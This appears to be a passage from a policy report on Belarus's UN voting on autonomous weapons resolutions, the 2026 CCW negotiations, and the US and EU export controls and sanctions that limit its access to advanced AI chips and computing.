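Russia has grounds to suspect that some supporters would like to leave the CCW. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged countries to prepare a "parallel process". But that complaint is about what might come later, since none of the three resolutions started treaty negotiations.

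Some states had objections but did not vote no. In 2023 the United States opposed any parallel process and thought it too early to negotiate a binding treaty, but voted yes because it expected the Secretary-General's report to be useful to the expert group. Iran objected to the vague definition of the weapons and the reference to human rights, but abstained.

The 2025 resolution is the best test of Russia's argument because the sponsors had dropped the New York consultations and supported the CCW. They welcomed the expert group's "substantial progress" and asked the convention's members to complete the work. Russia still voted against the resolution, though this version should have been much easier to accept if Russia's concern had been a rival forum.

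The votes on single paragraphs suggest where the resistance lay. Reaching Critical Will reports that in the plenary, five states voted against the request to the CCW, more than opposed any other paragraph put to a separate vote. Four opposed putting the subject on the next year's agenda, and one opposed the paragraph expressing appreciation for the New York consultations. The complaint about a rival forum fits the agenda vote, but it less clearly explains the opposition to the CCW request, which was about finishing the work in Geneva. The five states probably objected to that paragraph's last words, on future negotiations. The figures don't name countries, so the five may not include Russia or Belarus.

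Russia's other objections explain its votes better than its argument about forums does. Belousov also argued that autonomous weapons can do their tasks more efficiently than human operators and with fewer errors, and that existing international law already covers them. He opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium. A government with those views has good reason to vote against steps towards a treaty, whether in New York or Geneva.

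### Voting with Russia or because of Russia

Belarus depends on Russia, but the votes alone cannot establish that Moscow decides how Belarus votes. Two governments may vote alike because one instructed the other, because they trade favours across resolutions, or because they hold similar views about weapons. The cases in which Belarus or another of Russia's friends votes differently from Russia are more informative.

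On 1 December 2025, Belarus voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons but abstained on a broader one about AI in the military domain. The other five states that opposed the autonomous weapons resolution (Russia, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States) also voted against the broader one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

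Belarus abstained on the military AI resolution, which set up three days of new talks among states in Geneva in 2026 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, which set up no new talks. A government worried mainly about duplicate forums might have been expected to treat the military AI resolution more harshly. The comparison is imperfect, because the CCW's experts deal only with autonomous weapons and the new talks covered much more.

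The Assembly also voted that day to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. Nine states voted against, including Russia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belarus was not one of them, but the UN's summary does not show whether it voted in favour, abstained or was absent. Voting with Russia would have been natural, because Belarus hosts Russian nuclear weapons, a practice that Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor urges it to end.

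Russia was the only state to vote against the 2025 resolution on the Mine Ban Treaty. Belarus is a party to that treaty, so it had an obvious reason not to vote with Russia.

These votes show that Belarus does not copy every Russian vote on military technology. They do not amount to defiance, though, because each resolution passed by a wide margin and an abstention by Belarus did Russia no harm.

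Several of Russia's other close partners have supported the resolutions or abstained, so close ties to Russia do not by themselves determine a country's vote. In 2024 the three other EAEU members, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, as did Cuba and Tajikistan, another CSTO member. China, India, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria abstained. In 2025 Armenia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela were among the co-sponsors in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots.

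This comparison shows that a country can belong to Russia's economic union or military alliance and still vote yes. However, Belarus depends on Russia more heavily than Kazakhstan or Armenia does, and it is the only one of the three that votes with Russia every time, as one would expect if dependence influenced votes.

States also oppose or doubt these resolutions for reasons unrelated to loyalty to Moscow. India voted no in 2023, and there is no need to assume that Russia asked it to. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024, presumably because they fear a Russian attack and are wary of limits on weapons they might need. Belarus has its own arms industry, and its generals may simply want to remain free to develop or use autonomous weapons.

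Belarus also regularly promotes a disarmament measure of its own, against the development of new types of weapons of mass destruction. The First Committee adopted a Belarusian resolution on the subject in November 2026. The Belarusian foreign ministry said 177 countries voted in favour and named Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan among 20 co-authors, according to SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. The idea goes back to a Soviet proposal of the 1970s, so it is hardly a break with Moscow.

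Belarus's disarmament diplomacy is partly about reputation. The Foreign Ministry says its work in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that also decides by consensus, aims to strengthen the country's "positive international image", and it describes Belarus as a "donor of international security".

The Belarusian resolution concerns weapons of mass destruction, and most autonomous weapons don't fall into that category, so Belarus can support it and oppose the resolutions on autonomous weapons without contradiction. Belarus would find it harder to use Russia's argument about forums. Its own resolution is a General Assembly text on a subject that belongs to the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva, and Belarus evidently does not think the resolution undermines the Conference.

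One piece of evidence suggests that Belarus prefers the CCW for its own reasons. The Monitor notes that Belarus has in the past wanted states to deal with cluster munitions there rather than in a separate treaty. Russia took the same position, so this does not clearly show whether Belarus was acting on its own preference or following Russia.

Belarus seems to make some of its own decisions at the UN and to have consistently chosen Russia's side on autonomous weapons. Solidarity with Moscow is probably part of the reason, since few states make that choice and Belarus makes it regularly. The votes don't show how large a part it plays.

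### The CCW talks in 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026. In 2023, CCW members had told the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The group adopted a report at its last session, which ended on 4 September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down.

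The next decision was up to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The week before, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting an agenda. Russia had refused to consent unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda again on the first day of the Review Conference.

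Once the talks began, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries favour negotiating a binding ban. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

According to Løvold, the majority gave way during the last night. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open. Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and that the talks will continue until 2028.

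This outcome badly weakens the argument that states should leave the subject to the CCW. Russia had told the First Committee that the CCW's expert group was the "only and best forum", and then would not let the convention's members negotiate. This was consistent with its opposition to a binding treaty from the start. But governments that want binding rules have little reason left to wait for the CCW, and Løvold concludes that they will have to look elsewhere.

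Belarus seems to have played no prominent part. In an account of the final night, Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text and does not mention Belarus. As a party to the convention, Belarus could have blocked the proposal by itself, but it did not need to because Russia was already objecting. It will also be able to block any instrument the CCW drafts by 2028.

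## US and European export controls on chips and AI

Belarus cannot lawfully buy advanced AI chips from the United States without a licence, and US policy is to refuse one. Explanations of this restriction often conflate four measures with different dates and purposes, one of which the United States has never enforced. All four are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

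| Measure | Legal text | Date | Reason | Items covered | Policy for Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country Group D:5 | Supplement No. 1 to Part 740, following 22 CFR 126.1 | Embargo 1993, column D:5 2013 | US arms embargo | Military items | General denial |
| War controls | Section 746.8 | March 2022, widened in April | Support for Russia's invasion | Electronics, computers and other technology, then the whole control list | Denial with narrow exceptions |
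| Advanced chip rules | Mainly section 742.6 | November 2023 | Military uses of AI, chiefly by China | Chips above set performance levels, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 3 of the AI Diffusion Rule | 90 Fed. Reg. 4544 | January 2025, unenforced since May 2025 | Keeping the most capable AI from rival states | The same chips, plus the weights of top closed models | Presumption of denial |

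### The arms embargo of 1993

Belarus is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table that sorts countries for export purposes, also marks Belarus in the other four D columns: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. The only other countries marked in all five are Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

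BIS copies the D:5 countries from a State Department list. Belarus has been on that list since 22 July 1993, when a rule in the Federal Register made it US policy to deny arms exports to "Byelarus" and many other countries, including every other former Soviet republic. Belarus was therefore presumably included as a successor to the Soviet Union rather than for its own conduct. The embargo predates Lukashenko's presidency by a year and the full-scale war in Ukraine by almost 29 years.

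Belarus's place on the list doesn't derive from its alliance with Russia either. Washington later removed most of the former Soviet states, including Russia, but kept Belarus. Russia returned to the list only in March 2021, when the State Department (2021) restored the policy of denial over Russia's use of chemical weapons.

BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) created the D:5 label by moving the existing embargo list into a new column, a change it described as one of "format only". The column mattered for military goods that the government was then transferring from the State Department's control to Commerce's. Exporters to D:5 countries could use few of the usual licence exceptions for these goods, and BIS would generally refuse a licence. Commercial graphics processors were not among the goods, and D:5 became important for AI ten years later, when BIS needed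 a ready-made list of countries for its chip rules.

### The controls of March 2022

The US imposed its broadest export controls on Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 2 March 2022, BIS imposed a licence requirement on items in Categories 3 to 9 of its control list, which include electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors and aerospace. It had done the same to Russia six days earlier. BIS's *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) cites Belarus's "substantial enabling" of the invasion as the reason. BIS wanted to restrict supplies to the Belarusian military and to stop goods passing through Belarus to Russia. Its main targets were the defence, aerospace and maritime sectors, not AI.

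The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications for licenses to export to Belarus under a policy of denial. It considers a few kinds case by case, including those for flight safety, humanitarian needs and supplies to subsidiaries of companies based in the US or allied countries. Companies with headquarters in Belarus cannot use the exception for subsidiaries.

The controls also apply to some goods made outside the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, an item made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant built with it, needs a US licence if the seller knows the item is going to Belarus. This matters for AI because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan. BIS exempted countries that adopted similar controls.

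A stricter version of the controls covers Belarusian "military end users", among which the Commerce Department (2022) included the police and intelligence organisations. The category therefore covers the agencies that use the Kipod video-search platform.

BIS expected the main requirement to produce 20 extra licence applications a year, and the foreign product rule another 100. These numbers are small for controls on a whole economy, possibly because direct American trade in such goods was small or because BIS expected most sellers to give up without applying.

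On 8 April 2022 BIS extended the license requirement to everything on the control list (*Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations*, 2022). In 2024 BIS also extended it to common business software that was not on the list, such as programs for managing company resources and computer-aided design.

### The chip rules of 2023

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later it extended the rules to dozens of other countries, effective 17 November 2023, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips elsewhere. Belarus came under the strictest version because it was in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo, and apparently not because of its own AI programme.

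The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will deny licences for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), but it presumed approval for most of the other countries it added to the controls, including Armenia and Kazakhstan. Members of the Eurasian Economic Union therefore face different rules, because only Belarus and Russia among its five members are under a US arms embargo.

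At the same time, BIS extended its controls on chipmaking equipment from China and Macau to 21 other embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. For Belarus, the extension largely duplicated the 2022 controls.

China has since obtained better terms than Belarus for some chips. On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing certain sales to China and Macau case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming denial. The change does not extend to Belarus. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 as one of the eligible chips.

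### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers published the weights.

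The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, and a large middle group could buy them within limits or through special authorisations. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the rule kept the strict controls already in place for Macau and the D:5 countries, which commentators called Tier 3.

Buyers in Tier 3 countries could not use the new exceptions, one of which would have let a buyer in a middle-group country such as Kazakhstan import computing power equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Tier 3 buyers also had no access to the programmes for approved data centres. The presumption of denial applied to the weights of closed AI models as well.

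Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the rule, and a year to meet some of its security requirements. Two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

BIS has been slow to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect. As of December 2026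 there is no sign that BIS has formally repealed it or begun to enforce Tier 3.

The rule's withdrawal changed very little for Belarus. The war controls and the 2023 chip rules came before the rule and still apply. The only substantial restriction lifted was the control on closed model weights, and companies that own such models rarely let the weights leave their own servers or those of a trusted partner. Tier 3 did not cause Belarus to lose access to chips, and the withdrawal did not restore that access.

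### One chip, three routes to Minsk

The chip rules measure a processor by its total processing performance: the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The H200's score is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. It applies to chips that score at least 1,600 in total and at least 5.92 per square millimetre of chip area. The H200 would meet both conditions, with about 19 per square millimetre.

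An American company would need a licence to sell an H200 directly to Belarus, and would probably be refused. The 2022 controls require a licence because the chip is an electronic component on the control list, and the 2023 rules also require one. Belarus's D:5 status alone would not block the sale, because the H200 is not a military item. A chip far below the 2023 rules' performance threshold of 4,800 would escape those rules but would usually still fall under the 2022 controls, so the threshold matters much less for Belarus than for China.

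If a dealer in Almaty, Kazakhstan, has bought the chip lawfully, sending it on to Minsk is a re-export and needs another US licence, and the answer would probably be the same. A dishonest dealer could send it by lorry without a licence, because goods move between Kazakhstan, Russia and Belarus without ordinary customs checks. The original seller is breaking the rules if it knows the chip is going to Belarus.

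The Minsk company would also need a licence if it opened a subsidiary in Almaty and kept the chip there, because the 2023 rules cover any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had put this in doubt, since that rule had moved the requirement to a different section. Quartz (2026) reported that the doubt mainly concerned Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is.

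An IT firm that moved its headquarters from Belarus to Vilnius after 2020 does not count as Belarusian under this test, but it still needs a licence to send the chip to any office it has kept in Minsk.

If a Minsk company rents time on an Nvidia H200 chip in a foreign data centre, the rules on shipping hardware do not directly apply, because no chip enters Belarus. They can still apply to the data centre's supplier. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that sellers may need a licence if they know their chips will be used to train AI models for companies from D:5 countries, a group that includes Belarus, for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial work, such as training a model to sort photographs, is far from those uses.

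The Diffusion Rule would have made renting cloud computing harder for the largest projects. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud providers to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, because the provider could share responsibility for a violation. Cloud providers' commercial decisions matter more to ordinary firms. Amazon, for example, stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Belarus in March 2022.

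### The European Union's rules

The EU's measures are in Council Regulation 765/2006, which began as a response to repression in Belarus. After Belarus forced down a Ryanair flight in May 2021 to arrest a journalist, the EU banned sales of equipment and software for monitoring telephone and internet traffic. On 2 March 2022, the same day as the American controls, it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and other technology that could strengthen the Belarusian military.

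For the next two years the EU tightened its sanctions on Russia faster than those on Belarus. It closed much of the gap on 29 June 2024 with Regulation 2024/1865. The regulation extended the export bans, restricted the supply of IT consultancy, business software and industrial design software to the Belarusian state, and required many European exporters to prohibit their customers from reselling sensitive goods to Belarus. Its stated purpose was to stop Russia from using Belarus to evade sanctions.

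In October 2025 the EU banned the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government. It appears to have adopted a parallel ban for the Belarusian government on the same day. These service bans apply to the state and those acting for it, so they restrict a private company in the High-Tech Park less than a ministry, but the hardware bans apply equally to both.

### Integral and Planar

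Western governments have also sanctioned Belarusian companies by name. Integral, a state-owned chip maker in Minsk that dates from Soviet times, sells to Russian arms manufacturers. The United Kingdom sanctioned it on 1 March 2022 as a maker of military semiconductors. The United States appears to have sanctioned Planar, a Minsk company that makes equipment for producing and inspecting chips, in a later round.

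Such a listing, like the EU's of Synesis, goes further than an export control, which leaves payments and investment alone.

Neither company can fill the gap in AI chips. Planar helped a Russian centre in Zelenograd develop a machine for making chips with 350-nanometre features, a standard the leading manufacturers reached in the mid-1990s. Chips of that generation are useful in missiles, cars and household appliances, but not for training a language model.

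### Sanctions relief since 2025

The United States has been lifting sanctions on Belarus in exchange for the release of prisoners. In September 2025 its envoy, John Coale, announced relief for the state airline, Belavia, and in December for potash, a fertiliser and one of Belarus's main exports. By June 2026 Coale had also announced relief for two banks and the finance ministry, according to the Russian magazine *Профиль*.

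ABC News' *Belarus' authoritarian leader meets US envoy to push for lifting sanctions* (2026) reports that Lukashenko met a US envoy again that September to press for the removal of the remaining sanctions. Two days later the Treasury removed the paint maker Lakokraska and the timber and paper group Bellesbumprom from its sanctions list. *Минфин США по договоренности с Лукашенко отменил санкции против 2 компаний* (Мамаев, 2026) reports that Lukashenko freed 25 people as a goodwill gesture.

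None of this appears to have loosened the controls on chips or computers. The Treasury restricts whom Americans may do business with, but BIS decides which goods need a licence, and removing a company from the Treasury's list doesn't change the BIS rules. In August 2026 BIS still had Belarus in all five D columns. Belavia is a partial exception, because the relief was meant to let it buy aircraft parts, which are controlled goods. The relief for banks could also help indirectly by making it easier for Belarusian companies to pay foreign suppliers or cloud providers.

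### What the controls have done

The controls clearly prevent a Belarusian ministry from lawfully buying a cluster of Nvidia's best chips, and a manufacturer that wants to keep its American business will not help. It is much harder to show that Belarus would have bought such a cluster without the controls. The planned AI spending in "Digital Belarus" is at most about $22.5 million a year. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would buy 750 H200s, with nothing left for servers, buildings, electricity or staff. The allowance that the Diffusion Rule denied to Belarus was more than twice what this budget could have used.

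Little public information is available about Belarus's computing power. Its best-known machines are the SKIF supercomputers, which the United Institute of Informatics Problems developed with Russian partners under a Union State programme. One of them ranked 98th in the world in November 2004. No Belarusian machine has ranked near that level in recent years, and the national computing base for AI is not due until 2028. Belarus was already far behind before the chip export controls, so they cannot be the main cause of its weakness in computing.

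The evidence on diversion to Russia is mixed. The US and the EU both cited it as a reason for their controls, and Belarus's customs union with Russia makes it easy. The EU's 2024 alignment suggests that the 2022 measures had not closed the route. But Western components have reached Russian arms makers mostly through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so larger routes would remain even if the Belarusian one were completely closed.

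Software is harder to withhold than hardware. In January 2023 Lukashenko signed a law that lets Belarusians use programs, films and music from "unfriendly" countries without the owners' consent. Developers can also download open-weight models, including strong Chinese ones, and run them on modest equipment. A hospital analysing X-rays, for example, has little need for a thousand H200 chips. The controls therefore most affect the training of large models, which few people in Belarus seem to be attempting.

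The controls plausibly deepen Belarus's dependence on Russia and China, though the effect is easy to overstate. Belarusian officials already wanted to replace Western software. The controls add a practical reason to do business with other suppliers, because a buyer refused by Nvidia will look at Huawei's Ascend chips. There is little public evidence so far that Belarusian buyers have purchased these in large numbers. Huawei also has limited production and large customers in China, so Minsk may have to wait for chips.

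Although Russia has fewer chips to offer because it is under the same controls, it can provide cloud services and finished models such as Sberbank's GigaChat. Renting these would be cheaper for a Belarusian bank or ministry than building a data centre, but its data and the terms of its access would then depend on a Russian company.
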